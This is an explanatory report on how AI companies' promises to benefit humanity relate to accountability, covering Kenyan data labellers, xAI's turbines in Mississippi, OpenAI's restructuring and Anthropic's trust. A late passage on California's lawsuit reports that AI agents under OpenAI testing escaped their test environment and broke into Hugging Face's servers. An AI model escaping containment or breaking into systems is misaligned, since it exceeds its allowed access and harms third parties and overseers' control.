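Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in Kenya in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year after losing their jobs. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company that had never employed them. The employment court disagreed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision in September 2024. The rulings meant that a technology company could not avoid a Kenyan court merely by hiring through a contractor, but they did not establish that Meta had mistreated anyone.

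More than 140 of the moderators in the second case were diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in the case. The moderators were suing over their treatment, and nobody compared them with similar workers in other jobs, so the figure can't show how common the disorder is among data workers. They had also watched videos of killings and abuse, which may be worse than reading about them. Still, the diagnoses are stronger evidence of injury than the four interviews in the OpenAI case.

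No comparable ruling covers OpenAI. Four former workers on its Sama project petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate their conditions, but politicians decide whether to act on a petition. In December 2024 President William Ruto, who was courting the outsourcing industry for jobs, promised its representatives that a change in the law would stop such lawsuits.

Other companies give better answers than Sama did, at least on paper. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to developers, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the minimum wage in every country where it operates, warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop whenever they choose and runs an anonymous support line. Outsiders can hardly check the pay claim, because WageIndicator found little data on what these workers earn. An hourly rate can also overstate earnings if the employer makes deductions. In AlgorithmWatch's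 *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, one Kenyan moderator says workers lost money for missing accuracy or speed targets even when the material was hard to judge.

Workers have begun to collect the missing information themselves. *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a project run with DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, publishes reports, films and podcasts by data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria. It is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx drew up for French workers in 1880. In one of the films, Richard Mathenge, who worked on the OpenAI project, describes the conditions at Sama that led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union. The contributors chose to take part and the institute has a known position, so their accounts show what can happen but not how often. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*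 draws on a larger group, 116 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of them subcontracted by OpenAI, and found similar problems of pressure, insecurity and psychological harm.

A second Kenyan organisation, the Data Labelers Association, is campaigning for better pay and mental health care. It also opposes non-disclosure agreements that 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* calls draconian, under which workers risk punishment for telling a journalist, a union or a doctor what the job involved. Kenyan workers have drawn up joint demands with moderators in Germany, who also complained of low wages, outsourcing and poor health protection, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. Germany's labour laws are much stronger than Kenya's, so weak enforcement in poor countries can't fully explain these conditions.

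Organised workers can still lose their jobs if the client leaves. The Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator surveyed pay and conditions in 2026, while Meta was withdrawing from Kenya (WageIndicator, *Life After Meta*, 2026).

Data work fails the five-step test mainly at the first step, identifying a responsible actor. OpenAI pointed to Sama, which pointed to the rate OpenAI paid. Non-disclosure agreements also obstruct the third step, access to information. Cooper and colleagues would recognise this as the problem of many hands, but here companies created the problem by contract and could remove it the same way, for example by making the developer jointly liable for wages and health care.

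### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, and a grid connection of that size can take years. While they wait, some developers generate power on site with gas turbines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. They also emit fine particles, which raise the risk of heart disease and early death, and formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

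xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, did this twice. It opened its first data centre, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, near a historically Black neighbourhood called Boxtown. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center accused it of running 26 turbines there without permits, according to EHN's *Elon Musk's xAI faces lawsuit over unpermitted gas turbines*. In July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines, on condition that xAI fit the best available pollution controls.

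That same month xAI bought land in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border, to power its second data centre. It told the state's environmental regulator that it planned to bring in temporary turbines. Four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because each stood on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than twelve months. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out that even the smaller turbines are almost 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds, and that xAI stood them on concrete pads.

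xAI had 18 turbines in Southaven by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026. By June it had 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP's engineer calculated that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the level at which federal law treats a plant as a major source. Only the 14 smallest had the equipment that removes most of these gases.

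The NAACP calls xAI's plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area. It compares the most that xAI's turbines could emit if they ran constantly with what the next largest source actually emitted in a year, which was 743 tons. A fairer comparison is with the different set of turbines for which xAI's subsidiary obtained a permit in March 2026. Those turbines, on the same site, would emit up to about 425 tons. Permits and controls therefore make a large difference, and xAI was able to operate for months without them.

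The people living near the turbines are disproportionately Black. Black people make up about 39% of the population in Southaven and more than half in neighbouring Horn Lake, compared with about 14% nationally, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). Earthjustice, the environmental law organisation that represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that some homes are half a mile from the turbines and an elementary school is a mile away. Local ozone levels already exceeded the federal standard before the turbines arrived. These facts do not show that xAI chose the site because of who lived there.

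Evidence of illness is harder to find. NAACP members describe sleeping with earplugs, staying indoors and fearing for relatives with asthma, but linking a particular illness to the turbines would take years of data. Measurements around the first Memphis site are mixed. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone. University of Tennessee researchers found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived, but the average by only 3%, Time reported that summer.

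### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter when the government doesn't. The NAACP used this power in April 2026, asking a federal court in Mississippi to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Residents have separately sued over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. According to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*, xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of those claims.

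xAI's best argument in the pollution case is that it asked the regulator first and relied on the answer. This counts against the idea that it was trying to hide. However, it had just been through the same dispute in Memphis, and it went on adding turbines after January 2026, when federal rules restated that a turbine can count as stationary even if it sits on a vehicle.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case against xAI and have it dismissed, and Mississippi's governor urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests". The Southaven turbines help to power xAI's Grok. In October xAI supported the government's request that an appeals court pause the suit, writing that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reported.

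This is close to what Gebru and Torres describe. xAI cited its product's importance to everyone as a reason to delay a lawsuit by people living next to its power plant. The delay was clearly the purpose, because the brief asked for a pause. But xAI appealed to national defence, not to AI safety or the benefit of humanity, so the case supports a broader version of Gebru and Torres's charge.

The argument did not stop the suit. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss it. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she found the turbines were not mobile sources and the regulator's letter did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's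 claim that such citizen suits are unconstitutional. Her ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

The Southaven residents are better placed than the Kenyan labellers at the start of the five-step test. They know which company runs the turbines and who lives nearby, and they have obtained the company's emails with the regulator and photographed the site from the air. The fourth step failed at first because the regulator waived the permit, so there was no application for the public to comment on. The court then gave them another forum. The fifth step is missing, since the plant had been running for about a year when Brown ruled. Any penalties would go to the US Treasury, so residents would gain mainly from cleaner or fewer turbines.

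xAI and its supporters also point to investment, jobs and taxes. The investment is large, but a finished data centre employs few people for its size. Memphis has set aside a quarter of its property tax revenue from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles of its sites, which is a real benefit to places like Boxtown. It does nothing for Southaven and Horn Lake, which are in another state. Mississippi has meanwhile offered xAI tax exemptions for a further data centre in Southaven.

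### Estimating the health costs

Most data centres take their power from the grid, so the pollution they cause is released out of sight, at distant power plants. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the health costs of this pollution. It estimates how much electricity data centres use and which power plants supply it, then uses a US Environmental Protection Agency model to calculate how far the pollution spreads and how many people it makes ill. Finally, it assigns a monetary value to each asthma attack, lost working day and early death.

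"The Unpaid Toll" concluded that by 2030 American data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, at a cost that could exceed $20 billion. The burden per household in the worst-affected communities, many of them poor, could be 200 times that in the least affected.

These numbers depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The total is a forecast that assumes rapid growth in demand and a particular mix of power plants. Most of the dollar figure reflects deaths rather than medical bills, because economists value each life at over $10 million. A single assumption can also change an estimate greatly. Han and colleagues put the health cost of backup generators in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, at $220 million to $300 million a year if the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow. The cost would be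 ten times as high if they emitted the full amount. The study is good evidence that the harm is substantial and unevenly spread, though it doesn't reliably measure the exact size.

This harm fails the second step of the five-step test. The model can estimate how many people downwind will die early, but not which ones, and no family can prove that a relative died because of a data centre rather than traffic or a steelworks.

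### Water and electricity bills

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, and the power plants that supplied them used several times more. That is a tiny share of national water use, so the problem is local and depends on whether the area is dry or its water supply is fragile. In Memphis the concern is the aquifer that provides the city's drinking water, and xAI promised to build a plant that would recycle wastewater for cooling instead. Companies can also use sealed cooling systems that evaporate almost no water, but these usually need more electricity, which may expose other people to more air pollution.

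Data centres can raise their neighbours' electricity bills in two ways. A utility may build power lines and plants for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. Extra demand can also raise the price of power for everyone. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, generators bid for payments to be available at times of high demand. The grid's independent monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for 2025–26, and households eventually pay part of that. Poor households suffer most because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity.

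Berkeley Lab researchers found, however, that between 2019 and 2024 average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Most of the AI building boom came after that period, and new plants and power lines may now cost more than customers save by sharing that fixed cost.

Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the costs its data centres create. State regulators can enforce this promise, unlike a promise to benefit humanity, because they set rates and can write such terms into binding tariffs. Customers can object in the public proceedings where regulators set the rates.

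## How naming all of humanity as the beneficiary can hide who loses

A promise to benefit humanity is harder to enforce than a promise about electricity rates, partly because it concerns a total. Suppose that a new AI system makes 1,000,000 people better off by 10 units each, where a unit is some measure of money or wellbeing, and makes 20,000 people worse off by 200 units each:

| Group | People | Change per person | Total change |
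|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 1,000,000 | +10 | +10,000,000 |
| Losers | 20,000 | −200 | −4,000,000 |
| Everyone | 1,020,000 | about +5.9 on average | +6,000,000 |

A company could truthfully report that the total is positive, that the average gain is 5.9 units per person and that 98% of people are better off. But each loser has lost twenty times what each winner gained, and the average doesn't show this because it would be the same if everyone had gained 5.9 units.

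When the Guardian asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025 about AI's demand for energy, he said that what AI would give back, even just for the climate, was "going to far outweigh the energy costs". Müller and Spielkamp cite this as an example of techno-optimism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Hassabis may be right that the benefits will be greater overall, but people who live beside a gas turbine breathe its exhaust now, and they would share any improvement in the climate with everyone else.

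Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticize longtermism, which also counts the interests of future people and so can make the total gains look even larger. They argue that adding up gains and losses only seems neutral, because it assumes that a large enough gain for some people can justify a loss to others. Anyone who believes in basic rights may reject that assumption.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

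In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what became a standard test in economics for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The example passes this test because if each winner gave up 4 units, the 4,000,000 raised would exactly cover the losses, and each winner would still be 6 units better off.

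The test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers, and Kaldor regarded actual compensation as a political question that economists could not settle. Amartya Sen later pointed out that if the winners do pay, the test is unnecessary because nobody is worse off, and if they don't, the losers have little reason to call the change an improvement.

Accountability requires someone to check whether the winners have paid what they owe, and to make them pay if they haven't. The compensation test requires only that the winners could pay. OpenAI could have paid more to the Kenyans who labelled violent text for it, so their case easily passes the test even though they never received the extra money.

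The test also tends to undercount harm to poor people when economists measure gains and losses in money, because they often value a loss by what people would pay to avoid it. A poor family might be able to offer $20 a month for cleaner air and a rich one $500, even if the pollution makes both equally ill. And money can't fully make up for some losses, such as an early death.

### "Safety for whom?"

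At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when her abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets the remark as asking "safety for whom?" and connects it to the work of Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who suggests that people who write about AI have long assumed a universal subject. Logicians write "S knows that p" as though it made no difference who S was, and feminist critics respond by asking who S is.

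The same question is useful for claims about benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the hospital software by asking which patients it failed. Its forecasts had looked sound for patients in general.

Suchman says nobody has specified who the universal subject is. In a 2003 essay, the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter made the stronger claim that one kind of person, the white, Western, middle-class man, has come to stand for humanity as a whole, while Black and Indigenous people count as less than fully human. She calls this the "overrepresentation" of Man. Silva and Oduro, who test the idea on published research, argue that the definition of AI safety works in the same way, because it determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They also criticise AI ethics, citing earlier work that used Wynter to fault that field for seeking universal answers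 in Western philosophy.

Suchman's question is easy to put to any company, but Wynter's claim is harder to test because it concerns what people picture when they say "humanity". AI companies test their safeguards mostly in English, so people who speak other languages get less protection, whatever the reason. This habit fits Wynter's argument, but it could also be because English data is plentiful and most of the developers speak English.

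Universal language can also help the people it overlooks. American abolitionists quoted "all men are created equal" against slaveholders, though a slaveholder had written it. A promise to all of humanity could give a Kenyan labeller or a resident of Southaven a similar claim, if someone has the power to enforce it.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, like the duty a trustee owes to a child who will inherit. If the trustee is dishonest, the child or a guardian can sue, but humanity has no guardian to sue on its behalf.

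OpenAI also promised in the charter to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It made a more specific promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. An outsider could at least argue about whether a rival had reached that point, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to benefit everyone.

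The word "humanity" also tends to hide a conflict in OpenAI's mission. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so success would threaten the wages of many of the people AGI is supposed to benefit. They might still gain overall through cheaper goods or public payments, but that would depend on governments that OpenAI doesn't control.

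As a tax-exempt nonprofit, OpenAI has to describe its mission to the US tax authority every year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI said it wanted to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money, and wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In 2018 it dropped a promise to share its plans openly, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". For 2024 it cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

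The removal of "safely" attracted the most attention. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed it in the filing, and Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed all safety language when it became a for-profit company. The timing makes this less damning, since the filing covers 2024 and the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI had also used almost the same short sentence in its 2018 charter. The tax form did not change OpenAI's legal purpose, which is in its certificate of incorporation.

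The disappearance of "evenly" matters more here. OpenAI still promises "broadly distributed benefits" in its charter, but benefits can be broad without being even. The gains in the worked example would satisfy that promise because they reach 98% of people.

OpenAI's chief executive set out new principles in April 2026 (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). He did not repeat the charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity, although the charter remains in force. He wrote that OpenAI should minimise "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones, and that it deserved enormous scrutiny. But he explained the company's push to build data centres around the world by its "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". As critics say such rhetoric does, this justifies construction by a benefit to everyone without mentioning the identifiable people who live near it.

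### The 2025 restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Its nonprofit parent controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profits above a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public good. A separate nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

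The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to serve. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity", though only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect its attorney general.

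OpenAI gave up the plan to remove the nonprofit's control after the two officials intervened. Defending the revised plan to California's attorney general in May, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had thought a public charity the most effective vehicle for the mission, and that the nonprofit's large shareholding would pay for many benefits. In October, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object, on conditions that appear in full in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

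- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company.
- OpenAI has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before changing the company's mission or control, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
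- A court in San Francisco settles disputes under the agreement.

This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with a forum that can ask questions and is backed by a court. It exists because OpenAI had promised to serve humanity. An ordinary company could have changed its structure without asking an attorney general who supervises charities. OpenAI's language therefore had the opposite effect here from the one Gebru and Torres describe, and the company's first proposal suggests that it found the obligation inconvenient.

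However, the agreement does little to show who loses. It mentions a particular group at risk only once, in a promise to keep reducing risks to "teens and others". OpenAI must report publicly each year to "demonstrate its progress" towards the mission, but it does not have to report on people its work has made worse off. In her announcement, Jennings described "underserved communities" as people who would gain access to information.

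The rule that puts the mission first is also limited to safety and security. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, welcomed the rule in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) but regretted that it did not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying. The rule could also fail to protect data workers and people who live near data centres, unless a forum accepts that the workers' pay or the residents' air quality is a safety issue.

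Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the deal, counted 11 directors on the Foundation's board, 9 of whom also sat on the company's board. The agreement required a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI met that requirement six weeks before the deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The nine shared directors owe a duty to humanity when they act for the Foundation and a partly different duty to shareholders when they act for the company.

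### Who can take OpenAI to court

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued to enforce the original promise. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a money-making business. Musk now owns a competitor, so he had reasons to sue besides humanity's interests.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk's lawyer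 reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk could at least point to his own donation, but most of the people OpenAI promised to benefit have given it nothing. Charity law generally leaves it to attorneys general to act for them. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the 2025 agreement because of the emerging evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition could not reopen the agreement itself because only Bonta and OpenAI are parties to it.

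Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a more specific incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from its risky practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

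Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the agreement's promise of regular meetings and timely information did not get him what he needed. He could still sue, because the nuisance and business laws apply to companies whether or not they have promised to benefit humanity.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

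Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. To protect that purpose from its investors, it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the trust holds a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, a number that rises in stages to a majority of the board.

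Anthropic's trust avoids the worst weakness of OpenAI's arrangement, since the trustees who choose the directors do not also sit on the company's board or profit when its shares rise. But the trust is set up to serve a purpose, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Anthropic can enforce its terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not say in its 2023 announcement how large it had to be.

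Because Anthropic's trust isn't a charity, no attorney general supervises it on humanity's behalf the way Jennings supervises the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's guardians are more independent, but a public official can take OpenAI's to court. Someone harmed by either company's models has no say in choosing the guardians and would have to sue under some other law.

### When broad benefits are real

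Charities often serve the public at large, and few people find that suspicious. A cancer research charity can't list the patients it will save, so the law has long let a public official act for the beneficiaries. But cancer researchers seldom ask a particular neighbourhood to bear the burdens of their work, and ordinary charities have no shareholders. By contrast, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's employees and other investors own most of OpenAI.

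Some dangers do threaten everyone, and "humanity" is then the accurate word. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, though people without savings or a doctor would probably suffer most. Bonta used universal language against OpenAI when he warned that a future loss of control could endanger "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". Public nuisance law protects the community at large, so describing the victims broadly strengthened his case.

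A benefit offered to everyone can also help poor people most. A free chatbot that gives sound medical advice is worth more to someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic than to someone with a family doctor. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) offers some evidence of similar levelling among about 5,000 customer support agents, many of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced and least skilled. However, the study measured output, and an employer can keep the profit from faster work.

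*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom were given an AI adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their sales and profits. But results improved by 15% or more for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by nearly a tenth for those who had been struggling. The researchers suggested that the struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. Newer models may give better advice, but in this experiment the average hid the struggling owners' losses.

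Access is also uneven, though the gap has been narrowing. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that people in richer countries used Claude much more, with use per person about 0.7% higher for every 1% of extra national income per person. That same month Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had been growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

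The money from selling AI goes mostly to its owners. Under the 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation got a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the public had benefited from this exchange, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the number of extra shares. It also warned that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

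Even so, $130 billion would make the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world, able to compensate a great many people. A commission that advised OpenAI on its nonprofit had consulted hundreds of organisers, business leaders and members of the public. *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), the commission's report, says that many of them face AI's perils "without guarantee of ownership in its promises". When the restructuring closed, OpenAI committed $25 billion of the Foundation's money to curing diseases and to technical work to make society resilient to AI. It gave no timetable, and neither purpose includes paying people whom AI has already harmed.

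## The argument that longtermism and eugenics shaped this language

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that AI companies' habit of speaking for all of humanity comes from seven overlapping movements. They say these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Their account of this history is the most disputed part of their work.

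### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres start by pointing out that people disagree about what AGI is. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to their paper, collects some definitions. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, described a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, described a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people treat building something so ill-defined as the obvious next step.

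They looked for the answer in the writings of leading figures in the field, in investigative reporting on who funded whom, and in historical scholarship on eugenics, according to Jaiswal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California sterilised people by force under such a programme from 1909 to 1979.

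2. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley championed transhumanism, the idea that humanity should transcend its own biology. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

3. Transhumanists began to organise in the late 1980s. Genetic engineering now promised to improve people within a single generation and by personal choice, without state control over breeding. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics. Its supporters say it has nothing to do with the prejudices of the first wave, which Gebru and Torres doubt.

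4. Six more movements grew up around transhumanism and shared many of its members.

5. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the leading AGI companies.

6. The drive to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic project of creating a superior being.

The initials of the seven movements make up the acronym TESCREAL:

| Movement | Central belief | Early landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman" | Huxley's 1957 essay |
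| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit through technology and free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will overtake people and abruptly transform the world | Singularity Institute, 2000 |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | The blog LessWrong, 2009 |
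| Effective Altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Work by Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres say that four features unite these movements, the first being their shared history and membership. This link is strong for the Extropians, who called themselves transhumanists, and weaker for Effective Altruism, which began as an effort to fight global poverty. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a root, so eugenics is no longer the only one.

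The movements also share a story in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. Sam Altman has predicted "unlimited intelligence and energy" before the end of the decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called doom the default outcome of a badly designed AGI. A company can use the promise of paradise to justify building AGI, and the threat of doom to argue that the work should be left to people who say they are careful.

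Gebru and Torres cite, as evidence of discriminatory attitudes, messages from a 1996 Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and later support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100 and added points only for IQs above 120. Some of this is plainly racist. But quotations selected from thirty years of writing can't show how common such views are among the thousands of people involved, or whether the people now running AI companies hold them.

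The evidence on funding is better. Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor, gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel after the institute's 2010 conference, and he invested in their company. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to Effective Altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. Of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year or so, $500 million came from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

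### Four consequences for the present

Gebru and Torres say the pursuit of AGI has led companies to build systems with no defined scope, which nobody can properly test and which consume resources that other people need. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, saw investors walk away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models were then poor at those languages. Datasets have also grown too big for their makers to check. In December 2023 the organisation behind LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images for training image generators, took it down after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

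The last two consequences directly concern accountability. Describing a system as a person draws attention away from the company that made it, and describing AGI as a safety problem lets a company present itself as a protector of humanity while it sells unsafe products. In the passage Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres write that this framing "allows" companies to do so. This claim about effect is more cautious than DAIR's summary, in which the movement uses such language "to evade accountability".

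### Bostrom's arithmetic

Longtermism matters to the charge because it seems to supply a moral excuse. If the future could contain enough people, a tiny improvement in its prospects might outweigh almost any harm done today. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gave the best-known version of the sum:

1. Earth will stay habitable for about a billion more years and could support a billion people at a time. If each lives about a century, that makes room for 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

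2. Someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>.

3. The expected gain is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives.

The sum assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether the person exists now or might exist in a million years. Many philosophers reject the last assumption, because a person who is never born doesn't miss anything.

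Bostrom also estimated that a future of digital minds could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Giving this figure only a 1% chance of being right, he valued reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>. His own figures give 10<sup>30</sup>. This error, a factor of ten billion, makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to be wary of this kind of calculation.

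A company might exploit this reasoning. "The Unpaid Toll" forecast about 1,300 premature deaths a year from American data centres. On Bostrom's smaller figure, a developer could outweigh a year of those deaths by lowering the risk of extinction by about one in eight trillion. No court or regulator could measure such a small change, so nobody could prove that the developer had failed to achieve it.

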